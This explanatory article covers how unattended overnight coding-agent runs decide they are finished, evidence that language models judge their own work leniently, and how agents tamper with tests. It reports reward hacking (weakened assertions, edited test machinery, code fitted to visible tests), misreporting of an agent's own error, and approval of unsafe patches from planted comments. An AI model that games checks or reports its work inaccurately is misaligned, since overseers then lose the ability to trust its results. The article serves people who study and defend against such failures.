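# Trusting unattended overnight agent runs that check their own results

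## How an unattended run works and how it decides it is finished

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and change things on a computer. It keeps working until it finishes the task or something stops it. In an unattended run, the agent works, usually for hours, without anyone reading or approving its steps as they happen. The user sets a task, leaves, and later reads a report, often the next morning. Most of these runs, and most measurements of them, are in software development, partly because other programs can test code.

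In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer with no screen that wakes five times a day and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on eight of Holloran's repositories (project folders that keep a full history of changes). The agent sorts bug reports, repairs failing builds and writes features that Holloran requested the night before. It then opens pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the main version), which Holloran reviews and merges.

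The completion check determines whether the work is ready for a person to review. A model, a fixed script or a person can carry it out, but overnight it is rarely a person. How far the morning report can be trusted depends heavily on who or what did the check, and on what evidence.

### The loop, the harness and the transcript

Agents work in a loop. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the software in Codex, the company's coding agent, calls the model and then performs the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. Each instruction to perform an action is a tool call. The software sends the results back to the model, which then outputs the next tool call. When the model responds without a tool call, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

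The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, starts each turn, keeps the files and decides when the session stops. An ordinary session stops when the model judges that it should, which for Claude means judging that it has completed the task or needs more context (Anthropic, *Loop engineering*, 2026). The user then checks the result and writes the next prompt. No one does this during an unattended run, so the harness needs other rules for when to start another turn and when to stop.

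As the agent works, the harness keeps a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The transcript is the model's record of the session, and it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On long tasks it does not fit, so Codex may compact the context, summarising the relevant information and discarding details that seem less relevant. Claude Code does the same. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose important details and suggests a small script that puts critical instructions back after every compaction. After ten hours, an agent may be working from a summary of earlier summaries of the user's request and its own work so far.

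Developers usually check whether code works with automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected one. A test run ends with an exit code, by convention 0 for success and another number for failure, so a script can act on the outcome by checking that number. When no test exists for the quality in question, developers often have one model judge another's work. The judge receives the work, or an account of it, along with a question about it, and returns a verdict or a score.

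Any such checker, whether a model or a script, must be judged against the ground truth, which is the actual state of the work, established without relying on what the agent says. Researchers use two numbers to compare checkers on this basis. The false alarm rate is the share of sound results that a checker wrongly flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used for checkers that give a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad result gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the scores separate the two groups completely.

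### A migration from 18:00 to 08:00

In a hypothetical example, a developer maintains a service with 40 modules, all of which depend on an old library (a package of ready-made code). The service has 200 automated tests. At 18:00 the developer tells an agent to move the service to a new library. At 08:00 the next morning, the developer finds a report from the agent that it has moved all 40 modules and that all 200 tests pass.

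A developer who relies on an unattended run has to trust four things. The first is the work, which is the changed code and may not behave as the old code did. The second is the check, which is the decision that the job was done. The third is the report, which is the agent's own account of the run. The fourth is the record, which is the transcript and logs the developer would need to reconstruct what happened if anything looked odd.

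The work, the tests, the report and the record can each fail separately. Thirty-nine modules may be sound while one still calls the old library through a wrapper. The last full test run may have been at 02:00, before later edits. The report may omit a module that the agent could not convert. The record may be incomplete, or it may be in a folder that the agent could write to all night.

### Claude Code's /goal: a second model reads the conversation

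Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command for unattended runs, but the two commands work differently. Anthropic and OpenAI revise these features almost monthly, and the details below are as of early December 2026. In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition also serves as the instruction, so Claude starts a turn immediately. Setting a goal does not change which actions need approval. In Manual mode, Claude still asks before any tool call that the settings do not already allow, so a run that starts at 18:00 could wait all night for an answer. For unattended work, Anthropic directs users to auto mode, which approves tool calls without a person.

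Each time Claude finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. On Anthropic's own service this is by default Haiku, the company's light model line, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The small model acts as evaluator and returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

- "Not yet met": Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
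- "Met": the harness clears the goal and writes an "achieved" entry in the transcript.
- "Impossible": the evaluator has judged that nothing could ever satisfy the condition. The harness clears the goal and writes a "failed" entry with the reason.

The evaluator calls no tools, so it can't run commands or open files. In Anthropic's words, it "can only judge what Claude has already surfaced in the conversation". If Claude runs the migration's test suite and the tool output shows "200 passed", that is decent evidence, because the test program rather than Claude produced the line. But if Claude writes that every module now uses the new library without showing a search that would prove it, the evaluator has only Claude's claim to go on. It may well answer "not yet met" and ask for proof, though the design doesn't force it to. After a compaction, part of the conversation is a summary, so the evaluator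 would probably have to judge the early hours of the run from that summary.

Anthropic presents the separate evaluator as a cure for stopping too soon, because Claude no longer decides for itself what is "good enough". That seems right for an agent inclined to quit at module 25. The evaluator helps much less when an agent wrongly believes it has converted all forty, because the evaluator reads that agent's mistaken account. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), written by a developer who uses five to ten agents a day, recommends that a separate agent, rather than the one that did the work, verify whether it is good. Osmani doesn't count the evaluator behind `/goal` as that second agent, since it checks only whether the transcript shows that the stated rules were met, not whether the content is any good.

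Users can limit the length of a run by adding words such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal's condition. Claude then reports its progress against that clause, and the evaluator judges it from the conversation, as it does everything else. The condition "all tests pass, or stop after 20 turns" is also literally met once 20 turns have passed. An "achieved" entry on such a goal could therefore mean either that the tests pass or that the run reached its turn limit, and the developer could tell which only from the reason beside the entry.

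A goal can end or stall without a verdict on the work, so a silent terminal in the morning doesn't necessarily mean the job is done. Four kinds of error clear the goal: a failed login, an exhausted credit balance, a context overflow that compaction could not fix, and a model that is no longer available. If the server is overloaded or the connection drops during an interactive session, recent versions of Claude Code retry up to three times and then pause the goal. If Claude only answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, the harness stops the loop but leaves the goal set. The harness also skips the evaluation for any turn that ends while a background command or helper agent is still running. After this work has held up a goal for 30 minutes, Claude gets a prompt to check what is running and fix or stop anything stuck. Later prompts come after an hour and then every two hours.

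### Codex Goals: the working model audits itself

Developers were running agents in loops before either company offered a command for it. Osmani recalls hand-written shell scripts, including Geoff Huntley's "Ralph loop", that restarted the agent each time it stopped. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described OpenAI's version of 30 April 2026 as its own take on the Ralph loop, built mainly from prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. OpenAI made the feature generally available on 21 May, promising in its announcement (reproduced in gihyo.jp, 2026) that Codex would keep working toward a milestone "even across hours or days".

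The text of a Codex Goal is both the opening prompt and the criterion for completion. When a turn ends, the harness starts another with a continuation prompt if the Goal is active and within its budget, no other work is pending and the user has typed nothing. That prompt tells the model to check the objective against concrete evidence before it declares success. OpenAI lists this evidence as files changed, commands run, tests passed, benchmark output, generated artifacts or research evidence. If the evidence supports completion, the model itself marks the Goal complete.

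Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a Goal, or move it to "budget-limited". When Codex reaches the budget, it should summarise its progress and blockers instead of claiming success. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, the harness holds back the next one so that the session does not keep looping without acting. The model may also be able to declare a Goal "blocked", but only after the same obstacle has recurred for at least three turns in a row. This rule comes from the Chinese developer site CSDN, which reprints what it presents as the wording of the tool the model uses to update a Goal.

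In this check, the model has access to more than the evaluator in Claude Code does. At 07:00 the working model can open module 17, search all 40 modules for the old library's name and run the 200 tests again, and an audit that does these things is based on the current files. This gives better grounds for confidence than no audit, but the model is still judging its own work. If it misread the task at 18:00, it carries the same misreading into the audit, and models tend to grade their own work leniently. The audit is also an instruction, which a model can follow thoroughly or superficially. OpenAI's descriptions of the standard differ slightly. The guide to Goals requires evidence and does not accept that the model "believes it is probably done" as grounds for completion. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex will stop "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", and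 that they can treat the run as a background task that needs no monitoring.

### Stop hooks: a fixed script decides

In the third kind of check, a script rather than a model decides whether the run is finished. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in its cycle, and a Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code passes the script the agent's last message, the location of the transcript and a list of background tasks still running. The script can run the 200 tests itself without using any of this data. If it exits with code 2, the session continues, and Claude receives the script's error message as the reason. If it exits with code 0, the session may stop.

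A Stop hook that only runs the test command could let the migration end with tests failing, because many test programs signal failure with exit code 1. Anthropic's guide to hooks explains that, for most hook events, the harness treats any code other than 0 or 2 as a fault in the hook, and by default it shows a notice and lets the action proceed. Anthropic's sample script for a related event, which occurs when a task is being marked as completed, avoids this problem. It runs the tests, and if they fail, it prints a message telling the agent to fix them and exits with code 2.

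If a hook blocks the agent from stopping eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn, so a stopped session doesn't prove that the script ever passed. Every tool call resets the count, so an agent that keeps trying repairs can run until morning. Both harnesses give a hook script ten minutes by default, so a test suite that takes longer needs a higher limit.

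Codex also has Stop hooks, but it supports fewer types. Claude Code's `/goal` is a Stop hook that sends a prompt to a model, and Claude Code also offers an experimental "agent" hook, in which a helper model gathers its own evidence by reading files and running commands before it answers. Codex accepts both types in its settings but skips them and runs only scripts, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. It also requires the user to review and trust each script hook, and it skips any hook whose definition has changed since that review. This keeps unreviewed commands from running, but a developer who edits the hook in the evening and forgets to approve the change gets no scripted check that night.

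A script checks the real files when it runs, so wording in the transcript can't affect its result. But it performs only the check it was written to perform, which can be the wrong one. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. A scheduled job started coding assistants overnight, uploaded their saved changes and wrote a report. One night no assistants started, because the program file had moved the day before. To detect leftover work, the job compared each assistant's branch (its separate line of changes) with the copy on the server. All twelve differed, so the morning report listed twelve pieces of finished work that had failed to upload, under a headline that called it a quiet night. No model error was involved. The same "failed" line had appeared for twelve real runs two nights earlier, and Yuvanelis had not questioned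 it.

Tests have a similar limit, besides often being in a folder the agent can edit. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) observes that running an agent until the tests pass works when the tests describe the job. Tests check what the developer already knows about, and they tend to miss the important failures. Kenny's example is a screen that looks complete but stores nothing.

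### Writing a condition that can be checked

All three checks depend on what the developer wrote at 18:00. "Move the service to the new library" is a fair instruction to a colleague, but it is a poor completion condition because it does not settle whether a module that still loads the old library as a fallback counts as moved, or whether the tests have to pass. An agent could reasonably stop at several different points. A vague goal can also keep a run from ending at all. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that used Codex to search open-source software for flaws, describes "find bugs in [X]" as one of the worst goals in the firm's experience. The goal did not define when the work was finished, so Codex kept using tokens and reporting bugs with no practical effect.

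Anthropic recommends three ingredients: one measurable end state, a stated check that shows how Claude should prove it, and any constraints on what must not change along the way. OpenAI asks for the same three and adds the files and tools that the agent may use, a rule for choosing what to try next, and a description of when to give up and what to report. For the migration, a condition on these lines might read:

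```
/goal No file under src/ mentions the old library, and all 200 tests pass.
Prove it with three commands, run after the last edit:
  "grep -r oldlib src/" prints nothing;
  "npm test" exits 0 and reports 200 passed, 0 skipped;
  "git diff --stat START -- tests/" lists only tests/setup.js.
Change no other test file.
If you cannot move a module, leave it as it was, name it and give the reason.
```

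START is the version of the code saved at 18:00, and `tests/setup.js` is the one test file that has to change, because it opens a connection through the old library. The first command searches the source code for the old library's name. Requiring that no tests are skipped rules out a result in which 188 tests pass and the other twelve never run. The third command lists every existing test file that differs from its 18:00 version, so the user can check whether the agent followed the constraint instead of only asking it to. "After the last edit" means that a test run at 02:00 doesn't count if the code changed later.

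The same condition has a different effect under each check. Claude Code's evaluator can see only the conversation, so the condition requires Claude to put the proof there. In Codex, the condition gives the agent three specific commands to run when it audits its own work. With a Stop hook, the developer would put the commands in the script itself, so the result would no longer depend on whether the agent ran them or described them correctly.

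The last line of the condition covers partial success, which is a likely outcome for a job of 40 parts. A numerical target makes it clear which results fall short. In OpenAI's example, Codex must bring a response time below 120 milliseconds with the correctness tests still passing. An improvement from 180 to 135 does not count as done, and neither does a time under 120 with tests failing. If the benchmark cannot run, Codex must report that. For work without a clear pass or fail, OpenAI suggests defining grades of result in the goal in advance. Its example is an attempt to reproduce a finance paper whose original random seeds and training data are unavailable. Codex must distinguish in its final report between what it reproduced, what it only approximated and what it could not attempt. The parts of the migration could also be graded as moved and tested, moved but not covered by a test, or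 not moved.

A goal can be too specific. Trail of Bits gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug, asked for variants, and got nothing. When the engineers cut the description to one sentence about the class of bug, Codex found many. They reported nine, and the projects had already fixed three. Combining two aims in one goal also worked badly. In an audit of the compression library zlib, the agent kept returning to the same part of the code, so the engineers added a coverage requirement to the goal. Codex then pursued coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs. The engineers got much better results by giving each of the five most promising areas its own session and adding one session that could look anywhere.

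Trail of Bits also assumes that a model can satisfy any stated outcome in ways the writer did not intend. Its engineers therefore have Codex draft the goal, list the shortcuts a future model might take, and tighten the wording before the run begins. Codex still tended to skip parts of a codebase after explicit instructions to read all of it, so the firm wrote a tool, aicov, that tracks which lines the agent has read. For the 40-module service, the equivalent would be a check on something the 200 tests leave out, such as a script that sends the same requests to the old and new versions and compares what each writes to the database.

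## Why models judge their own work leniently

When Codex audits its work at the end of a Goal, the model that wrote the code also decides whether the code is good enough. Anthropic's engineers have seen agents praise their own mediocre work. This leniency has at least two sources, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

Self-preference bias is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality justifies. This bias depends on the text itself, so a model would overrate its own conversion of module 17 even if a developer pasted the code into a new session with no author's name on it. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A model with this bias would rate the module 17 code higher at the end of the session in which it wrote the code than in a new session.

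### Recognition, familiarity and hidden names

Early research on self-preference used short texts. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles, including some the judge had written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that GPT-4 recognises its own output and that recognition and preference are correlated. Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri offered a simpler explanation, also in 2024, based on perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is by those probabilities. A model's own output has low perplexity almost by definition. Wataoka's group found that judges gave low-perplexity text better marks than human raters did. If this fully explains self-preference, a judge doesn't need to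 recognise its own work, because it favours any text that is familiar to it and its own text is the most familiar.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish, though newer evidence slightly favours recognition. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to identify its own text, and to output length, than to perplexity. Under either explanation, removing the author's name should do little to reduce the bias, because the cue is in the writing.

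Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The models answered 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. Models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average, where the largest possible difference was seven places. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from a third of a place for the smaller Qwen model to nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the models' names showing, the bias shrank by 0.09 places, so anonymous grading, the obvious safeguard,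 had not reduced it.

### When the judge cannot tell

Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' ranks for the same answer to address the old objection that a judge may rank its own answer first because it is the best one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, by a wide margin. A count of self-votes therefore can't distinguish favouritism from a better answer. Comparing ranks for the same answer can show whether a model rates its own work higher than the other seven judges do, but not who is right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

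A less obvious but more important objection is that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Researchers had already learned to use questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and to count only the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. A judge that votes for itself in such a case looks biased, but these are by construction the questions it got wrong. A model that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, and then it will often choose the incorrect one, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compare this to a student who can't answer a question in free form and so does little better when it is multiple choice.

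Their control changes the author and keeps the difficulty. For each question that the judge got wrong, the researchers find another model that got it wrong too. They show the judge its own wrong answer next to a correct one, and separately the other model's wrong answer next to the same correct one. The measure of self-preference is the gap between the two rates:

```
self-preference =
    P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the correct one)
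  - P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the same correct one)
```

In an invented example, a judge model has answered 100 hard questions incorrectly. When it compares each of its wrong answers with a correct one, it picks its own 40 times. It picks the wrong answer 35 times when another model wrote it. A study without this second comparison would report that the judge wrongly prefers itself in 40% of cases. Only 5 percentage points of that are self-preference, because the judge makes the other 35 points of mistakes regardless of who wrote the answer.

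Those invented proportions are close to the real ones. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, covering nine datasets and sixteen models, and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the self-preference disappeared or reversed. The original finding held up worst on the news summaries from the 2024 research. On one set of articles, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary about 49% of the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries about 18 percentage points more often. This reversal rests on 59 cases, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior, so it is decent evidence that the original finding needed a control but weak evidence that GPT-4 marks itself down.

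The control has its own weakness, because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways and one may be easier to spot. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by keeping only pairs in which the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones.

Some bias remained. On a set of short Python exercises, seven of eleven judges still favored their own failed code by a statistically significant 1 to 10 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own failed answers by about 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B by about 23, though the equally large Llama 3.1 70B did so by only 7. Larger models tended to retain more of the bias, which suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. However, all the judges were from 2025 or earlier, and the trend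 may not extend to current models.

The same doubt applies in part to the medical rankings. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own in the middle of the list on average. For a weak model, whose answers belong near the bottom, that would look like self-preference. The small positive figures for the two Qwen judges, whose answers the panel ranked last, could therefore come mostly from random ranking. Random ranking can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5, whose answers were near the top, or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were near the middle. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers almost a full position higher than the other judges did.

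For an overnight run, the split between errors caused by bias and errors caused by uncertainty affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. In the invented example, 40 wrong answers in 100 get through, and the developer is left with broken code whatever the cause. But if only 5 of the 40 get through because the model is judging its own work, a different judge of the same ability will probably fix little. A second model helps where it can solve what the first could not. Otherwise, the judge needs evidence beyond its own reading of the code, such as test output.

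### Rubrics, unit tests and real work

Many developers try to make a judge stricter by giving it a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria to mark separately, instead of asking whether the work is good overall. A `/goal` condition is close to a short rubric. Pombal and colleagues asked whether self-preference persists when every criterion has an objectively correct mark, so they chose criteria that a program could verify. One set was formatting instructions such as "no commas", and the other was 5,685 unit tests from 177 programming problems, each checking one behaviour of a program. Twelve models judged, by reading the output, whether it met each criterion.

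The researchers looked only at criteria that the output had failed, and counted how often each judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided each judge's rate for its own output by its rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models also gets a 1. On the formatting instructions, eleven of the twelve judges scored above 1, but only two by a statistically clear margin. On the unit tests, most judges were clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5.

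The figure for GPT-5 should be read with care because GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts on the unit tests correct. Twenty times a very small rate can still be modest. If a judge wrongly passes 1 in 200 of the tests that other models' code fails (an invented rate), a ratio of 20 means that it wrongly passes 1 in 10 of the tests that its own code fails. Its overall accuracy would look excellent but would be a poor measure of how well it catches its own failures, which is what matters in a self-audit.

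GPT-5's ratio could be high because the model fails only on hard problems, where its mistakes are subtle and any judge would miss them. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. For GPT-5 it stayed at about 14 among the hardest programs and fell to 7 among easier ones. For GPT-oss-120B it dropped to 1.1 among the hardest, so difficulty seems to largely explain that model's ratio on those programs. Grouping by difficulty is a looser control than matching wrong answers question by question, so some of the remaining effect may still be uncertainty, but uncertainty seems unlikely to account for a factor of 14.

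Models favor their own work more on criteria that call for taste than on criteria about facts. In a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics, the same researchers found more self-preference on items about communication than on items about accuracy, and comparatively little on whether the model had followed instructions. A criterion like "The new error messages are clear" is probably closer to the communication items than one like "no file under src/ mentions the old library". A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on the formatting instructions but did not remove it.

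In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of the twenty models tested favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. In the rubric study, however, the same model was nearly twice as likely to pass its own failed unit tests as other models', so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task and the measure as well as on the model. A developer therefore can't use a single correction for a given judge in every setting.

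Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer. Epoch AI, a research group, instead used tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the group sets for its employees. This result measures the quality of the models' work, not how they judged it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project in which GPT-6 Astra failed to recognize its own error. It set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test, though its own setup had caused them. An agent that misreads its own error in this way will pass the work even if it has no bias towards itself.

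### The same patch in a different turn

In all of these comparisons, the judge sees a finished text, usually in a new session. An agent that audits itself at the end of a run instead judges work that is part of the conversation it is continuing. Khullar and colleagues isolated the effect of this difference.

The software labels each turn of a conversation with a model as coming from either the user or the assistant, which is the model. The researchers had a model rate the same action, such as a code patch, in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user turn of a new conversation, as a proposal from an unnamed source. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the assistant's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response. Since the patch stays the same, differences in quality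 or style can't explain a change in the rating. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real bug reports in open-source projects. The reports were chosen because a weaker model had failed on them, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline format, which means a broken patch outranked a working one in about 1 pair in 100, counting a tie as half. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format (about 8 pairs in 100) and 0.89 in the same-turn format (about 11 in 100). These figures appear to be for a single model rather than averages over all ten, and the paper's text and chart caption name different models, so the exact sizes deserve less weight than the direction of the change.

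AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would stay the same if a judge added two points to everything it had written. It fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than the ratings of working ones. For a completion check, this is a bigger problem than uniform leniency, which a stricter pass mark could correct. When an agent is lenient mainly about its failures, its ratings lose some of the information that the pass mark relies on.

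Models were also more lenient about the risks of their own actions. In one experiment, the researchers planted code comments that posed as notes from the project's maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could alter. They kept the cases in which the model had followed the planted instruction and asked whether the patch should be approved. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

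Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. When the researchers changed the baseline prompt to attribute the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Instructions to judge "objectively" or "fairly" also changed little. All of these variations left the patch in a user turn, so they don't directly show whether such wording would help an agent still in its own session. The results suggest that the bias comes from the structure of the conversation and not from any statement in it.

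The format has most of its effect when the model really did produce the work, which again suggests that some form of recognition is involved. When the researchers placed one model's code in another model's earlier turn, as if the second model had written it, the bias in the coding tasks was much smaller and often vanished. The exceptions were mostly outside coding. In a set of scam emails and malware warnings with pre-written actions, models still judged actions more leniently when the format attributed those actions to them.

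This can mislead anyone who tests a judge before relying on it. The convenient method is to collect a fixed set of good and bad patches, insert them into the conversation and see how well the model tells them apart. On such a set, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, the same as the baseline. A developer would conclude that asking the agent to check itself doesn't make its judgments worse, choose a pass mark on that basis, and then get an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.92 on the agent's own work.

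More reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of its code, and the bias weakened in some cases but not consistently. They think the bias may weaken because a long stretch of reasoning puts some distance between the model and the action it is rating. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and saw less self-preference in some models and more in others, notably the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference from higher reasoning effort on the formatting instructions.

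Nobody has yet shown what inside a model produces self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment bias, in which people put more into a failing plan because they chose it, but similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared cause. Developers train models to act as coherent assistants, which plausibly contributes to the bias, because an assistant that has just delivered a patch is more coherent if it then defends it. Khullar and colleagues also cite related research in which models corrected mistakes from an outside source but failed to correct identical mistakes in their own output.

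### A session full of the model's own work

By 07:00 the agent migrating the 40 modules has thousands of lines of its own output in context. It has written the conversions, explained why each was sound and marked most of them as done. The prompt asking it to audit the result arrives as the next turn in the same conversation, so the setup is nearly identical to the previous-turn format.

The strength of the bias in such a session is unknown. Khullar and colleagues had a model write a patch in a single action and then rate it. They did not study sessions with many turns or the effect of compacting a long transcript. The bias could be stronger in a long session because the agent has more earlier statements to stay consistent with, including its own verdict from 23:00 that module 17 was finished. But if the bias depends on the model recognising its own turn, it might be weaker, since much of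 the night's work survives compaction only as a summary, and code that the agent reopens from a file arrives as tool output rather than as its own words.

The medical study found no clear change in self-preference between two-turn and eight-turn conversations, which is mild evidence against a steep rise with length. But its judges read complete conversations from the outside, and eight turns with a simulated patient are very different from ten hours of tool calls. The self-preference experiments of Roytburg and Pombal used only single answers.

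A completion check on the whole migration has to get every module right, so even a moderate drop in the agent's ability to tell good conversions from bad can make the check much less reliable. Suppose 4 of the 40 conversions are wrong and the agent reviews each module once. If each review catches a bad conversion 9 times in 10, the agent finds all four in about 66% of runs. If leniency lowers that rate to 3 in 4, it finds all four in about 32%. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the reviews as independent.

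The harness can limit how much depends on judgement. The raters in these experiments worked from the text of a patch or an answer, without test results. A test program that prints "3 failed" leaves little room for a generous reading. The bias has more room to affect decisions around the test run, such as whether an intermittent failure matters or whether to spend another half hour on an odd log line. It can also affect whether the agent reruns the tests, because an agent that rates its last edit as certainly correct has less reason to check it.

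Claude Code's `/goal` uses a separate evaluator, so the agent doesn't judge its own work, but the default evaluator is Haiku, which belongs to the same family as the model that did the work. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were also more lenient toward models from their own family. Ansari and colleagues found a similar bias, although their family figure includes each judge's ratings of its own answers. A related model is still likely to be a better choice than the agent itself. Whether it is as good as a judge from another company probably varies from model to model, as the bias does.

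To counter self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant part of the transcript into a new context and asking for the rating there. This takes little effort, but developers may still skip it because a follow-up question in the existing session is simpler to build and costs less when the service can reuse text it has already processed. A new session with the same model also doesn't remove self-preference, and the model may misread the same instructions in the same way.

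A developer can roughly measure the leniency in a particular setup by recording the agent's verdict on each module before running an independent check. After a few dozen modules, the record will show how often "done" was wrong. The verdicts must come from the agent judging its own work during real runs, because a trial on a colleague's old code would probably miss the bias, as the fixed test sets did.

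## Tests that are edited, weakened or satisfied without doing the work

A line such as "200 passed" is good evidence only if the agent has not changed the tests, and it often can change them. It can also read the tests and write code that passes them without doing what was asked.

A pass counts as evidence because faulty code would probably have failed. Suppose that 30 of every 100 overnight migrations contain a serious fault, that the tests catch 26 of those, and that sound code always passes (the numbers are invented). Then 74 migrations pass, and 4 of them are faulty, about 5%. Now suppose that in half of the 26 failing cases the agent gets a pass by changing the tests, or by fitting the code to them, without fixing the fault. Then 87 migrations pass, all reported the same way in the morning, and 17 of them are faulty, about 20%.

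Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent meets the measure of success without doing the work it is meant to measure. In one form, test tampering, the agent edits, deletes, skips or weakens tests, or the code that runs them, so that they pass.

### Changed tests, changed machinery and fitted code

Alibaba's Qwen Team trains coding models by rewarding them when a project's tests pass, so training can also reinforce any trick that makes the tests pass. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team describes an automated review of how its model Qwen-Turbo attempted tasks from real open-source projects. Three of the behaviours the review counted directly involve tests.

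| What the agent did | Signs in the log | Share of attempts | Passed the final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tests or expected values | weaker assertions, skipped tests, rewritten expected outputs | 3.7% | 47% |
| Changed the test machinery | new settings for timeouts, retries or which tests run | 8.3% | 41% |
| Fitted code to visible tests | special handling of the tests' sample inputs or file names | 30.0% | 52% |
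| All attempts | | | 60% |

The Qwen Team calls the test machinery the evaluation harness, which is separate from the harness that runs the agent. 30% is probably too high an estimate of deliberate cheating, because the review looked for suspicious behaviour and some tasks do require special handling of particular inputs.

Attempts with any of these behaviours passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to its preparations, which had already closed several known leaks. Agents may also take shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, and then fail anyway. A developer's own project folder usually hasn't been prepared this way, so the same behaviour could succeed more often there.

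### A weakened assertion and a legitimate repair

An assertion is the line in a test that compares the program's result with the expected one. Suppose that one of the 200 tests in the migration creates an invoice for 100 with 20% tax. The agent's conversion of module 17 drops the tax, so the total comes out as 100 and the test fails. The agent then edits the assertion:

```
// at 18:00
expect(invoice.total).toBe(120);

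// at 08:00
expect(invoice.total).toBeDefined();
```

The original line fails for any total other than 120. The new one passes if the invoice has any total, so 100, 0 and -5 all pass. The suite still has 200 tests, skips none and exits with code 0.

An edit to a test can also be correct. Another test might check that a lost connection produces an error called `OldLibError`. The developer asked for the new library, where the same error is called `NewLibError`, so the expected name is out of date. After the agent changes the name, the test still fails on any other error, so it is as strict as before.

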